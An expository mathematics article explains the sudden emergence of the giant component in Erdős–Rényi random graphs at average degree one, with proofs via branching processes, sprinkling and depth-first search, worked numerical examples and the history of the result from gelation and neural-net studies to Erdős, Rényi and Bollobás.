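# The Erdős–Rényi giant component: its sudden emergence at average degree one, and its use as a picture of AI capability jumps

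## What happens when a random graph's average degree passes one?

A random graph is a network in which chance decides which points are linked. As long as each point has fewer than one link on average, even the largest connected cluster is tiny compared with the network. Once the average exceeds one, a single cluster, called the giant component, holds a fixed share of all the points, while every other cluster stays tiny. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi described this change in *On the Evolution of Random Graphs* (1960), and some writers on artificial intelligence have since used it as a picture of abilities that seem to appear suddenly as a system grows.

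### Vertices, edges and components

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges, each joining two vertices. In a railway network, the stations could be the vertices and the stretches of track the edges. Erdős and Rényi suggested the growth of railway, road and electricity networks as an application, but warned that a realistic model would have to drop the assumption that all connections are equally likely.

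The graph has n vertices. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that end at it. A path is a chain of edges leading from one vertex to another. A component is a set of vertices connected to one another by paths and to no vertex outside the set. A vertex with no edges is a component of size one. C1 is the largest component and C2 is the second largest.

A component with no cycles (closed loops) is a tree. A tree on k vertices has k − 1 edges, the fewest that can connect them. A component's complexity is the number of edges it has beyond that minimum, which equals its edges minus its vertices plus one. A tree has complexity 0, and a component with exactly one cycle has complexity 1.

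A new edge either links two separate components, which reduces the number of components by one, or joins two vertices already in the same component, which creates a cycle.

### Two ways of choosing the edges

Erdős and Rényi began with n vertices and no edges. At each step, they joined a pair of vertices chosen uniformly at random from the pairs not yet joined. They called this process the "evolution" of the graph and treated the number of edges per vertex as a kind of time.

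Most later work uses a second version, G(n, p), which joins each pair of vertices with probability p, independently of the other pairs, instead of adding edges one at a time. The number of edges is random, but for large n it varies little. A graph with a million vertices has about 500 billion pairs. If p is one in a million, the expected number of edges is about 500,000, and the actual number is typically within a thousand or so of that. Erdős and Rényi already regarded the two versions as nearly equivalent for most of their questions. Independent edges make calculations easier, so the theorems below refer to G(n, p), while the simulation adds edges one by one.

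The quantity that matters in both versions is the average degree, c. Each edge adds one to the degree of two vertices, so

c = 2 × (number of edges) / n.

In G(n, p), each vertex is joined to each of the n − 1 others with probability p, so its expected degree is p(n − 1). Setting p = c/n gives an average degree of almost exactly c and about cn/2 edges, so the threshold at c = 1 falls at n/2 edges. In their 1960 paper, Erdős and Rényi put the threshold at c = 1/2 because they used c for the number of edges per vertex, which is half the average degree.

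Erdős and Rényi showed that the degrees in a random graph approximately follow a Poisson distribution, the usual law for counts of many independent rare events. When the average degree c is 1, about 37 per cent of the vertices have no edges, another 37 per cent have one, 18 per cent have two and 8 per cent have three or more.

### What the theorem claims, and for which graphs

The results hold "with high probability", which means that the probability of the stated outcome tends to 1 as the number of vertices n grows. They do not guarantee what any particular random graph looks like. In a graph with a million vertices, 600,000 edges could, with tiny probability, all fall among the same 1,096 vertices and leave the rest unconnected.

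They also describe sizes by order, meaning how a size grows with n once constant factors are set aside. A component of order log n has a size that stays within a constant multiple of the natural logarithm of n. Three orders appear in the theorem, and they separate quickly:

| Order | n = 1,000,000 | n = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| log n | about 14 | about 21 |
| n^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
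| n | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

A thousandfold increase in n adds about 7 to ln n and multiplies n^(2/3) by 100. A cluster of order n^(2/3) has many vertices, but its share of the graph shrinks towards zero as n grows, from about 1 per cent of a million vertices to about 0.1 per cent of a billion.

In words, the result is this. If the average degree is below one, every component is at most of order log n. If the average degree is exactly one, the largest components are of order n^(2/3). If it is above one, the largest component contains a fixed fraction of all vertices, a fraction that depends on the average degree and not on n, and no other component exceeds order log n. Joel Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, gives the modern statement for p = c/n, which in symbols runs:

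- c < 1 (subcritical): |C1| = O(log n)
- c = 1 (critical): |C1| = Θ(n^(2/3))
- c > 1 (supercritical): |C1| ∼ y(c)·n and |C2| = O(log n)

The vertical bars denote the number of vertices. O gives an upper bound on the order of growth, Θ gives both upper and lower bounds, and ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The fraction of vertices in the giant component, y(c), is the positive solution of 1 − y = e^(−cy), which comes from following edges outward from a single vertex.

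Below the threshold, every component is a tree or has a single cycle, and nearly every vertex belongs to a tree. Above it, the giant component has many interlocking cycles, while the others are still trees or have a single cycle.

The order of C1 changes twice, from log n to n^(2/3) and from n^(2/3) to n. Erdős and Rényi called this a double "jump" and "one of the most striking facts concerning random graphs". *The evolution of random graphs* (Bollobás, 1984) also describes the structure as changing suddenly near n/2 edges, and examines closely what happens there. The critical case covers a narrow range of average degrees around one, called the critical window, in which the sizes of the largest components vary from one run to the next.

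### A million vertices

Suppose we add random edges one at a time to a million vertices. For a long while, almost all the components with edges are isolated pairs. Erdős and Rényi calculated when trees of each size first appear, and their formulas here give about two trees of three vertices after 1,000 edges and about five trees of four vertices after 10,000. Components with cycles become common only when the number of edges is comparable with the number of vertices.

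Spencer reports a typical computer run on a graph with a million vertices. At 400,000 edges, where the average degree c is 0.8, the largest component had 168 vertices. At 600,000 edges, where c is 1.2, it had 309,433.

| Edges | Average degree c | C1 in Spencer's run | C1 by the theorem | Components in all, by Erdős and Rényi's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.8 | 168 | order log n | about 600,000 |
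| 500,000 | 1.0 | not reported | order n^(2/3) | about 500,000 |
| 600,000 | 1.2 | 309,433 | about 313,700 | about 404,000 |

The theorem predicts the larger figure well. For c = 1.2, the equation for the giant fraction gives y ≈ 0.3137, or about 313,700 of a million vertices, and the run's figure was 1.4 per cent lower. A gap this small is unremarkable, since the theorem gives the exact share only in the limit of large n.

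The smaller figure looks worse at first, because log n is 14 and the run produced a component twelve times that size. The difference lies in the constant factor that the notation O(log n) hides. Erdős and Rényi worked it out. Written in terms of average degree, their estimate for the largest tree is

(log n − (5/2) log log n) / (c − 1 − log c),

give or take an amount that stays bounded as n grows. At c = 0.8 the denominator is about 0.023, so each unit of log n counts for roughly 43 vertices. The log n term alone would give about 600, and the full expression gives about 313. Both overshoot, because for a graph of this size the bounded error is still as large as the quantity under estimation.

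Their formula for the expected number of trees of each size is more useful here. It gives about 0.8 trees with 168 or more vertices, so one should expect a largest component of 168 vertices. The hidden constant also gives an early sign of the transition. It grows from 43 at c = 0.8 to about 190 at c = 0.9 and about 20,000 at c = 0.99, and is infinite at c = 1. Erdős and Rényi remarked that one could have guessed from this that the largest tree at the threshold would be fairly large.

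### What changes gradually and what changes fast

The procedure does not change at 500,000 edges. Each new edge is added by the same rule and raises the average degree by the same two-millionths. Several other features of the graph pass through the threshold so smoothly that an observer tracking only them could easily miss the transition. The number of components falls by almost exactly one per edge up to 500,000 edges, since nearly every edge links two separate components. After that it falls slightly more slowly, because some edges now land inside the giant component, but at 600,000 edges the total is only about 4,000 higher than if it had kept falling by one per edge. The share of vertices with no edges declines steadily, from 45 per cent at c = 0.8 to 30 per cent at c = 1.2.

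C1, by contrast, grows abruptly. In Spencer's run, the first 400,000 edges produced a largest component of 168 vertices, a gain of about one vertex for every 2,400 edges. The next 200,000 edges added more than 309,000 vertices, about 1.5 per edge. Even at 600,000 edges, about 686,000 vertices lie outside the giant component, spread over about 404,000 components with an average size of 1.7. The same tree formula suggests that the largest of these has only about 200 vertices.

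The giant component keeps growing well past the threshold, but more and more slowly. The equation for y gives 17.6 per cent of all vertices at c = 1.1, 31.4 per cent at 1.2, 58.3 per cent at 1.5 and 79.7 per cent at 2. These percentages are the same for a million vertices as for a billion, so the contrast between the two sides of the threshold sharpens as the graph gets larger. With a billion vertices, the largest component would have only about 400 vertices at c = 0.8 and about 314 million at c = 1.2.

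## Why does the giant component appear at average degree one, and why is there only one?

Suppose we start at one vertex of a random graph and list every vertex connected to it by a path. The length of the list depends mainly on how many new vertices each listed vertex adds on average. If that number is below one, the additions dwindle and the list soon ends. If it is above one, the list has a chance of growing until it includes a fixed share of the graph. The number equals the average degree c, so the threshold is one.

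### From a vertex to a family tree

Breadth-first search finds the component of a vertex v by building a list of vertices, starting with v. It examines the vertices in the order they were added to the list, and adds any of their neighbours that are not yet on it. When it has examined every vertex on the list, the list is v's component.

The number of v's neighbours is roughly Poisson with mean c. Each neighbour w has, on average, c edges besides the one the search used to reach it. Edges are independent, so each vertex not yet on the list is still a neighbour of w with probability c/n. A vertex at the end of an edge therefore has c + 1 edges on average, one more than a vertex picked at random.

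While the list is short compared with n, each vertex on it adds an independent, roughly Poisson number of new vertices, with mean c. The list therefore grows approximately like a branching process, a family tree in which each member independently has a random number of children. Spencer traces the theory to 1873, when Francis Galton asked in the *Educational Times* what proportion of the surnames in a colony would die out after a given number of generations. Henry Watson, a clergyman, took up the problem, and these are now called Galton–Watson processes.

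A component may contain cycles, unlike a family tree. Below the threshold this makes little difference, because nearly every vertex lies in a component that is a tree. Markbreit (2026), in *Percolation on Finite Graphs*, a set of notes on a course by Michael Krivelevich, proves that the expected number of vertices in components with a single cycle stays below a constant that does not depend on n.

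### Below one, the mean size is 1/(1 − c)

The first member of the family has c children on average, c² grandchildren and c³ great-grandchildren. If c is below one, the expected size of the whole family, including the first member, is

1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1/(1 − c).

The mean family size is 2 at c = 0.5, 5 at c = 0.8, 10 at c = 0.9 and 100 at c = 0.99. Because the mean is finite below the threshold, every family is certain to die out.

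The formula gives the mean size of the component containing a randomly chosen vertex. This is larger than the average size over all components, because a component with 100 vertices counts 100 times in the first average and once in the second. At c = 0.8, a million vertices form about 600,000 components, or 1.7 vertices per component, but the component containing a random vertex has a mean size of 5.

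In a finite graph the mean is slightly below 1/(1 − c), because some edges lead back to vertices the search has already found. *A moment-generating formula for Erdős-Rényi component sizes* (Ráth, 2017) proves that the main correction shrinks in proportion to 1/n but grows like 1/(1 − c)⁴ near the threshold. For a million vertices, it lowers the mean of 10 at c = 0.9 by about 0.005. At c = 0.99 it would lower the mean of 100 by about 50, and the next term in the formula is of similar size, so the branching process is no longer reliable that close to one.

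### The survival equation and the root that Watson missed

Let z be the probability that the family dies out. If the first member has k children, the whole family dies out only if each of the k children's families does, which happens with probability z^k. Averaging over the Poisson distribution of k gives

z = Σ e^(−c) (c^k / k!) z^k = e^(−c) e^(cz) = e^(−c(1 − z)).

With y = 1 − z for the probability that the family survives for ever, this becomes the equation for the giant fraction:

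1 − y = e^(−cy).

One solution is y = 0, whatever the value of c. Galton and Watson saw that solution and concluded that every surname must eventually disappear, but they overlooked a second solution, which exists whenever c is greater than one. Both sides of the equation equal 1 at y = 0. As y increases, the left side falls in a straight line with slope −1, while the right side starts with slope −c and then flattens. If c is at most one, the right side stays above the left, so there is no positive solution. If c is greater than one, the right side starts out below the left, but at y = 1 it is above it, since e^(−c) is positive and 1 − y is zero. The two sides therefore cross exactly once in between.

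The probability that the family eventually dies out is the smallest solution of the equation for z. To see why, consider the probability that it has died out by a given generation. This is 0 at the start, and putting each value into the right side of the equation gives the next. For c = 2 the sequence runs 0, 0.135, 0.177, 0.193, 0.199 and so on. It always rises and cannot pass a solution of the equation, so it converges to the smaller one, z ≈ 0.203, and the family survives with probability 0.797. For c = 1 the only solution is z = 1, and the sequence rises slowly towards it: 0, 0.368, 0.531, 0.626 and so on.

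At c = 1, then, the family is certain to die out, although every generation has an expected size of one and the expected total size is infinite. Both can be true because very large families are rare, but not rare enough to keep the expected total finite. In the exact distribution that Spencer quotes, the chance of a family of at least k members is about 0.8/√k for large k, which is 8 per cent for k = 100 and 0.8 per cent for k = 10,000.

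For c above one, the equation has no solution in elementary functions, but a calculator finds it quickly.

| Average degree c | Giant fraction y | Estimate 2(c − 1) | Average degree outside the giant, c(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.176 | 0.2 | 0.906 |
| 1.2 | 0.314 | 0.4 | 0.824 |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | 1.0 | 0.626 |
| 2 | 0.797 | – | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.940 | – | 0.179 |

At average degree c = 3, only 6 per cent of the vertices lie outside the giant component, and most of these (5 per cent of all vertices) have no edges.

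The estimate in the third column holds only just above the threshold. Put c = 1 + ε, where ε is small, so that y is small too. Replacing e^(−cy) by the first terms of its series, 1 − cy + c²y²/2, turns the equation into

(c − 1) y = c²y²/2, so that y = 2(c − 1)/c² ≈ 2ε.

At c = 1.01, the giant component contains a fraction 0.0197 of the vertices, close to the estimate of 0.02. This fraction rises continuously from zero, but steeply. Adding one edge raises c by 2/n, so just past the threshold each edge adds about four vertices to the giant component.

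### What happens when the vertices run out

A surviving family grows forever, but a component has at most n vertices. Spencer calls the point at which the component stops growing like the family "ecological limitation". Once the search has found a fraction δ of the vertices, only (1 − δ)n are left to find, and the mean number of new neighbours per vertex drops from c to c(1 − δ).

The branching process still correctly predicts the number of vertices in large components. Bollobás and Riordan (2012), in *A simple branching process approach to the phase transition in G_{n,p}*, prove this by bounding the search above and below with two branching processes. For the upper bound, they add fictitious vertices so that every vertex has n candidates for neighbours, which makes the resulting family at least as large as the component. For the lower bound, they test only n − k candidates at each step until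 the search has found k vertices. If k is small compared with n, the two processes have nearly the same survival probability, so a random vertex belongs to a large component with probability close to y. The expected number of vertices in large components is therefore about yn.

A second calculation gives the same number from the other end. Spencer (2007), in *The Erdős-Rényi Phase Transition*, a set of lecture slides, follows the queue, meaning the vertices that the search has found but not yet examined. After the search has examined a fraction x of the vertices, it has missed any other vertex with probability (1 − p)^(xn), which is about e^(−cx). Taking away the examined vertices and the missed ones leaves

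queue ≈ n(1 − x − e^(−cx)).

The search ends when the queue is empty, which happens when 1 − x = e^(−cx). This is the same as the survival equation, so y is both the share of starting vertices from which the search grows large and the share of the graph that a large search covers.

In a graph with a million vertices and c = 1.2, if the search takes off, its queue grows to about 14,700 vertices by the time it has examined 152,000. The search has then found a sixth of the vertices, so the mean number of new neighbours has fallen to 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. The queue then shrinks, and it is empty after about 313,700 vertices, when the mean is 0.82. Just above the threshold, the queue grows until the search has found a fraction of about ε of the vertices, and it takes about as long again to empty, so the giant component contains a fraction of about 2ε.

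At its peak, the queue varies randomly by only a few hundred vertices, far too few to empty it early. A search therefore ends either almost at once or after reaching close to yn vertices. For fixed c, Markbreit proves this gap in component sizes by counting. A set of k vertices forms a component only if some tree of k − 1 edges connects it and no edge leads out of it. Adding up the probabilities over all such sets shows that, with high probability, no component has a size between a constant multiple of log n and a constant multiple of n.

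The size of the giant component varies little from one graph to another. Ráth also gives a short proof that it follows a normal distribution around yn, with a standard deviation proportional to √n. For a million vertices at c = 1.2, his formula gives a standard deviation of about 2,600. The run Spencer reported fell short of yn by about 4,300 vertices, or 1.6 standard deviations. His run fixed the number of edges in advance, which removes some of the variation, so the shortfall was a little more unusual than 1.6 standard deviations suggests.

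### Why two giants cannot coexist

The argument so far shows that about yn vertices lie in large components, but it doesn't rule out that they are spread over several giant components.

Suppose two components each contained a fraction δ of the vertices. Of the roughly n²/2 possible edges, δ²n² would join the two components, so each new random edge would merge them with probability about 2δ². With δ = 0.1, that probability is 2 per cent. In a graph with a million vertices, the chance that they would still be separate after another 1,000 edges is about two in a billion, and those edges raise the average degree by only 0.002. Spencer compares the giant component to Jupiter and the other components to the dwarf planet Ceres, with no second giant like Saturn.

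But, as he points out, showing that two giant components would be unstable doesn't prove that they never occur. New edges could in principle keep producing a second giant as fast as they merged the old one into the first. Averages don't rule out two giants either. Spencer asks in his slides whether there could be two components of the full size half the time. If there were none the other half, the expected total would still be correct.

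Erdős and Rényi closed the gap with a technique now known as sprinkling. It rests on the fact that the union of two independent random graphs on the same vertices is again a random graph. If an edge joins each pair with probability p₁ in one graph and p₂ in the other, it does so in their union with probability p, where

1 − p = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

We can therefore build G(n, p) in two rounds, adding the last few edges in the second. In Markbreit's version, p₂ is about (ln n)/n², which adds about (ln n)/2 edges on average. For a million vertices, that is about seven edges out of 600,000. The proof then runs as follows.

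1. Build the graph with p₁ alone. Its average degree is almost exactly c, so about yn vertices lie in large components, each with at least βn vertices for some constant β. There are at most 1/β of these components, a number that does not grow with n.
2. Between any two of them there are at least β²n² pairs of vertices. The probability that the sprinkled edges miss all of these pairs is at most e^(−β² ln n), or n^(−β²), which tends to zero.
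3. Since the number of large components is bounded, the sprinkled edges connect all of them with high probability. The combined component has about yn vertices.

Adding a few edges cannot join components of logarithmic size into a second giant, so only one remains. But the convergence in step 2 is very slow. With β = 0.1 and a million vertices, the bound on the probability of a miss is 0.87, which is too weak to be useful. Holding back 1,000 edges instead gives the two-in-a-billion figure above and changes the size of the giant component at c = 1.2 by less than 1 per cent.

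*A random walk among random graphs* (2024) sprinkles more edges, adding them with probability δ/n, where δ is a small constant. The roughly δn/2 added edges make a failure to merge extremely unlikely, but they also raise the average degree slightly. Because the fraction of vertices in the giant component varies continuously with c, the proof can then let δ shrink to zero.

Spencer wrote that he knew many proofs of uniqueness but none that was both simple and rigorous. *θ(p_c, Z^d)=0?* (2026), a paper on percolation (the study of how clusters grow as links switch on at random), gives a more recent argument that avoids sprinkling. It bounds from above, for every n and p, the probability that clusters of two given sizes exist at the same time. Summing this bound over all pairs of large sizes shows that a second giant is overwhelmingly unlikely.

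### A complete proof by depth-first search

The transition itself, leaving aside uniqueness and the exact size, has a proof that takes about a page and needs no branching processes. Krivelevich and Sudakov (2012), in *The phase transition in random graphs*, replace breadth-first by depth-first search. This search always continues from the vertex it found last, and it steps back only when that vertex has no unvisited neighbours left. At any moment every vertex belongs to one of three groups:

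- S, the vertices that the search has finished with;
- U, the vertices on the route it is following;
- T, the vertices it has not visited.

Each time the search tests whether an edge joins two vertices, it tosses a biased coin that gives "yes" with probability p, so the graph is generated as the search proceeds. The proof uses three facts: each edge the search finds moves one vertex from T to U, the vertices in U always form a path, and no edge joins S to T, because the search has tested every pair between them and found none.

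Let p = (1 + ε)/n, with ε small. Suppose the search stops after εn²/2 tests, a fraction ε of all the pairs. By then it has found about ε(1 + ε)n/2 edges. Krivelevich and Sudakov show that the path U now has at least ε²n/5 vertices.

With a billion vertices and ε = 0.1, the search has made 5 × 10¹⁶ tests and found about 55 million edges, so S and U together contain at least 55 million vertices. S cannot have reached a third of the graph, because at the moment it did, U would have held at most about 55 million vertices and T more than a third of the graph, and the search would have tested over 10¹⁷ pairs between S and T. Now suppose that U has fewer than 2 million vertices, which is ε²n/5. Then S has at least 53 million. If S has exactly 53 million, T has about 945 million, which gives 5.01 × 10¹⁶ pairs between them, and a larger S would give even more. The search must have tested all these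 pairs, but it has made only 5 × 10¹⁶ tests, so the path formed by U must have at least 2 million vertices. In general, the number of pairs exceeds the number of tests by about ε²n²/20, less a term of order ε³n², so the argument requires ε to be small.

The same counting argument gives a component of at least εn/2 vertices. If U became empty at some point after the early stages, the search would have tested every pair between S and the rest of the graph. But the number of edges found by then implies that there are more such pairs than the search has tested. So U never becomes empty in that period, and all the vertices found during it belong to one component.

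Below the threshold, with p = (1 − ε)/n, a component can have more than k vertices only if the search finds k edges within fewer than kn consecutive tests. On average, kn tests find only (1 − ε)k edges, and the probability of finding k shrinks exponentially with ε²k. When k = (7/ε²) ln n, this probability is so small that its sum over all the places where such a run could begin, of which there are fewer than n²/2, tends to zero as n grows. So with high probability no component has more than (7/ε²) ln n vertices.

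These bounds extend to all values of c on either side of one, since adding edges never makes the largest component smaller. But εn/2 is only a quarter of the true size, 2εn. As Bollobás and Riordan note, the method determines the size of the giant only up to a constant factor. It also does not show that the giant is unique.

It does, however, give a path whose length is proportional to n. The existence of a giant component does not guarantee such a path, as *Long paths and Hamiltonicity in random graphs* (2015) points out. A star, in which one central vertex has an edge to every other, is connected, but its longest path has only three vertices. Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi had proved that the long path exists in 1981, with a harder proof. The exact length of the longest path is still unknown. *On the Performance of the Depth First Search Algorithm in Supercritical Random Graphs* (Diskin and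 Krivelevich, 2021) shows that depth-first search typically finds a path of about ε²n vertices, and cites lower and upper bounds of 4ε²n/3 and 7ε²n/4 for the longest path in the graph. For a billion vertices at c = 1.1, these bounds put the longest path at roughly 13 to 18 million vertices, in a giant component of 176 million.

### The components that stay small

Erdős and Rényi found that the largest component below the threshold has, to leading order, (ln n)/(c − 1 − ln c) vertices. The constant comes from the branching process. For large k, the probability that a family has exactly k members is proportional to k^(−3/2) α^k, where α = ce^(1−c), which equals 1 at c = 1 and is smaller for every other c. The number of components with k vertices is n times this probability divided by k, since each such component contains k possible starting points. This number is therefore proportional to n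 k^(−5/2) α^k, and components of size k stop appearing when it falls below one. Ignoring the power of k, that happens at k = (ln n)/(−ln α), where −ln α = c − 1 − ln c. Including the power of k gives the term −(5/2) ln ln n in Erdős and Rényi's more precise estimate.

Near the threshold, with c = 1 − ε, the denominator is about ε²/2, so the largest component has about (2/ε²) ln n vertices. Krivelevich and Sudakov's bound of (7/ε²) ln n has the same form but is 3.5 times as large.

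Since α is below 1 on both sides of the threshold, the same reasoning applies to the small components above it. This leads to a duality rule that the graph left after removing the giant component looks like a subcritical random graph with n(1 − y) vertices and average degree c(1 − y).

The rest of the graph has n(1 − y) vertices, and an edge still joins each pair of them with probability c/n, so its average degree is about c(1 − y). The last column of the table above gives the values. The only extra condition is that these edges must not form a component larger than the giant, and they would hardly ever do so anyway, because c(1 − y) is always below one. The further c rises above one, the sparser the rest of the graph becomes.

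The rule comes from looking only at families in the branching process that die out. Each child's family must then die out too, which happens with probability 1 − y, so the mean number of children drops from c to c(1 − y). Bollobás and Riordan call the restricted process the dual branching process.

Tree counts confirm the rule. In the formula that Markbreit derives, the number of trees with k vertices depends only on n/c and ce^(−c). Replacing n by n(1 − y) and c by c(1 − y) leaves both quantities unchanged, the first because the factor 1 − y cancels and the second because of the survival equation. For a million vertices at c = 1.2, removing the giant component leaves about 686,300 vertices with an average degree of 0.824. A random graph with that size and average degree has about 301,200 vertices with no edges, as does the original graph. The mean size of the component around a random vertex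 outside the giant is 1/(1 − 0.824), or about 5.7.

Just above the threshold, at c = 1 + ε, the graph outside the giant component has average degree about 1 − ε, so its small components are much like those of a graph slightly below the threshold. *Component sizes of the random graph outside the scaling window* (Nachmias and Peres, 2007) proves that, when ε shrinks slowly enough with n, the second-largest component and those that follow it each have about (2/ε²) ln(nε³) vertices. The factor 2/ε² is the same as below the threshold. The logarithm is of nε³ instead of n because only about nε³ components reach a size of order 1/ε², and the largest of the small components is one of these. With a million vertices and ε = 0.1, nε³ is 1,000 and the formula gives about 1,400 vertices, compared with 176,000 in the giant component.

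## Who discovered the transition, and what did Erdős and Rényi get right and wrong?

Erdős and Rényi were the first to prove how the components of a random graph change at average degree one, but others had already found the threshold. In the 1940s, the chemists Paul Flory and Walter Stockmayer calculated when small molecules link up into a gel. In 1951, Ray Solomonoff and Anatol Rapoport derived the equation for the fraction of nodes in the giant component while studying networks of neurons. Erdős and Rényi added the sizes of the components on both sides of the threshold and showed that there is only one giant component, but they were partly wrong about the threshold itself.

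### Gels

Flory in 1941 and Stockmayer in 1943 studied liquids of small molecules called monomers, each with f reactive groups that bond in pairs. At some point in the reaction, the liquid abruptly sets into a gel, because one molecule now extends through the whole vessel.

Suppose each monomer has f groups and a fraction p of all groups have reacted. A monomer reached through one bond has f − 1 other groups, each of which has reacted with probability p, so it leads to p(f − 1) further monomers on average. The gel forms when this number passes one, at p = 1/(f − 1). Half the groups must react if each monomer has three, and a third must react if each has four. The calculation assumes that all groups are equally reactive and that finite molecules contain no rings.

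At the gel point, a monomer with f groups has f/(f − 1) bonds on average, which is 1.5 for three groups, 1.33 for four and 1.01 for 101. As f grows, the distribution of bonds per monomer approaches a Poisson distribution and the critical average approaches one, so the random graph is a limiting case of gelation. Flory and Stockmayer worked with proportions in an effectively infinite vessel, so component sizes of order log n and n^(2/3) do not appear in their work.

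### Neurons

Solomonoff and Rapoport (1951), in *Connectivity of Random Nets*, considered N neurons, each with *a* axons (outgoing fibres) that end on neurons chosen at random. They wanted to know what share γ of the net one can reach from a given neuron by following axons. They noted that the same calculation applies to epidemics if the axons represent the people a carrier infects before recovering or dying.

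They traced the axons outward in rounds. Let u(t) be the expected number of neurons not yet reached after t rounds. The neurons reached in the latest round number u(t − 1) − u(t), and each of their axons misses a given neuron with probability 1 − 1/N. Hence

u(t + 1) = u(t) · (1 − 1/N)^(a[u(t − 1) − u(t)]).

Rearranging shows that u(t + 1) · (1 − 1/N)^(a·u(t)) has the same value in every round. One can therefore go straight from the first round to the last, and for large N the result is

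1 − γ = e^(−aγ).

This is the survival equation of the previous section, with a in place of c. Solomonoff and Rapoport used it to find the threshold of one axon per neuron and the initial slope of 2. Watson had accepted the zero solution for surnames, but Solomonoff and Rapoport rejected it above the threshold. By keeping N finite until the end of the calculation, they showed that the share reached cannot shrink to zero if a is greater than one.

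Their method tracks averages, so it can give the wrong answer when the number of axons varies between neurons. If every neuron has at least one axon, the tracing cannot die out at the start, and the equation gives the right share. But they also let a be an average, and in an epidemic some carriers infect nobody. The tracing then sometimes stops almost at once, and γ is the share reached in the cases where it continues. In a random graph with c = 1.2, γ is 31.4 per cent, but the mean share reached over all cases is only 9.8 per cent.

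Solomonoff and Rapoport wrote that a rigorous treatment would need whole distributions instead of expected values, and they left open how accurate their method was for a > 1. They could check it at a = 1, because Rapoport had solved that case exactly in 1948. For a million neurons, the exact formula gives about 1,250 neurons reached and the approximation gives about 1,410. Solomonoff published the promised exact treatment in 1952, in *An exact method for the computation of the connectivity of random nets*.

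By 1951, Solomonoff and Rapoport had published the location of the threshold and the equation for the giant fraction, with a heuristic derivation. They had no result on the largest cluster, its uniqueness or the sizes of the others. Axons have a direction, so a path from one neuron to another does not guarantee a path back, and the net does not divide neatly into separate clusters.

Erdős and Rényi seem not to have known this work. In 1960 they traced the counting of graphs back to Arthur Cayley and George Pólya, and mentioned that Pólya had started from chemical problems. In a five-page summary published in 1961, they suggested that random graphs could model the growth of organic and inorganic matter. None of the summary's six references is to Flory, Stockmayer, or Solomonoff and Rapoport.

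### 1959: when is the whole graph connected?

Gilbert (1959), in *Random Graphs*, introduced the model now written G(n, p) and studied the probability that the graph is connected. Erdős and Rényi (1959), in *On random graphs. I*, studied the same question for a random graph with a fixed number of edges. They showed that with (n/2) ln n + rn edges, where r is any constant, the probability that the graph is connected tends to e^(−e^(−2r)). For a million vertices, this gives 37 per cent at 6.9 million edges and 87 per cent at 7.9 million. The giant component appears far earlier, at 500,000 edges. Erdős and Hassler Whitney had obtained a partial result on connectedness in 1939, which they never published.

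Gilbert's article appeared in December 1959, and the journal received Erdős and Rényi's paper on the evolution of random graphs on 28 December. In that paper they mentioned the model with independent edges without naming Gilbert. They credited him in 1961 and added that his inequalities were not sharp enough to locate the threshold for connectedness.

### Counting trees until some vertices are missing

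The 1960 paper contains no branching process. Erdős and Rényi counted small components of every kind and worked out what was left over. They started from Cayley's formula, by which k labelled points can form k^(k−2) different trees. Multiplying by the number of ways to choose the points, and by the probability that exactly the right edges are present, gives the expected number of components that are trees with k vertices:

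n · (k^(k−2) / k!) · c^(k−1) · e^(−ck).

As edges are added, the number of tree components with k vertices rises to a peak at average degree 1 − 1/k and then falls. In a graph with a million vertices, two-vertex trees are most numerous at average degree 0.5, when there are about 92,000 of them. Trees of 100 vertices peak at average degree 0.99, with about four.

Multiplying by k and adding over all sizes gives the expected share of vertices that belong to trees:

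(1/c) · Σ (k^(k−1) / k!) · (c e^(−c))^k.

For c up to one, the sum equals c, so the share is 1 and practically every vertex belongs to a tree. Above one, the sum is less than c. It depends on c only through the product c e^(−c), which rises until c = 1 and then falls, so every value of c above one has a partner below one with the same product and therefore the same sum. The partner of 1.2 is 0.824, so at c = 1.2 the sum is 0.824 and the share of vertices in trees is 0.824/1.2, or 68.6 per cent. This partner is also the average degree of the graph outside the giant component, as derived from branching processes in the previous section.

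The missing 31.4 per cent must lie in components with cycles. Erdős and Rényi showed that small components with cycles hold a negligible share of the vertices, so nearly all the missing vertices belong to components larger than any fixed size A. They then added a small multiple of n new edges to merge these components. There are at most n/A of them, so there are at most 2^(n/A) ways to divide them into two groups. The chance that no new edge crosses a given, reasonably balanced division shrinks exponentially with n. If A is large enough, this chance shrinks faster than the number of divisions grows, so nearly all the missing vertices end up in one component. Later authors refined this argument into the sprinkling proofs described earlier.

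Cycles also give early notice of the threshold. For c below one, Erdős and Rényi found that the probability of at least one cycle somewhere in the graph tends to

1 − √(1 − c) · e^(c/2 + c²/4).

The limiting probability that a random graph with average degree c contains a cycle is 3 per cent at c = 0.5, 39 per cent at 0.9 and 79 per cent at 0.99, and it reaches 1 at the threshold, c = 1.

### The five phases

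In their 1961 summary, Erdős and Rényi divided the evolution of the graph into five phases. In terms of average degree, they are:

| Phase | Average degree c | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tends to 0 | Only trees |
| 2 | fixed, between 0 and 1 | Trees and a few components with one cycle |
| 3 | fixed, 1 or more | One giant component; most of the others are trees |
| 4 | a fixed multiple of ln n, up to ln n | The last small trees join the giant, and the graph becomes connected |
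| 5 | much larger than ln n | Connected, with nearly equal degrees at all vertices |

The giant component belongs to phase 3, at whose start the structure "changes abruptly".

During phase 3 the small trees "melt" into the giant one after another, the larger ones sooner. A tree with k vertices survives the addition of another n/(2k) edges on average, however long it has already existed. For a million vertices, this is 250,000 edges for an isolated pair and 50,000 for a tree of ten vertices. Erdős and Rényi also pointed out that near the end of the process, when only about n/2 pairs remain unjoined, the graph of missing edges loses its own giant component.

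Phase 3 includes the threshold, c = 1, which the summary covers in a single clause describing the largest component as having about n^(2/3) vertices and "a rather complex structure".

### "Close to n/2" is more than one case

Erdős and Rényi stated the n^(2/3) result for any number of edges N with N ~ n/2, meaning that the ratio of N to n/2 tends to one. Bollobás pointed out in 1984 that this is false. The result holds at exactly n/2 edges, but a surplus or deficit much smaller than n can make it fail. If the graph has n/2 + s edges, where s is small compared with n but at least √(ln n) · n^(2/3), the largest component has about 4s vertices.

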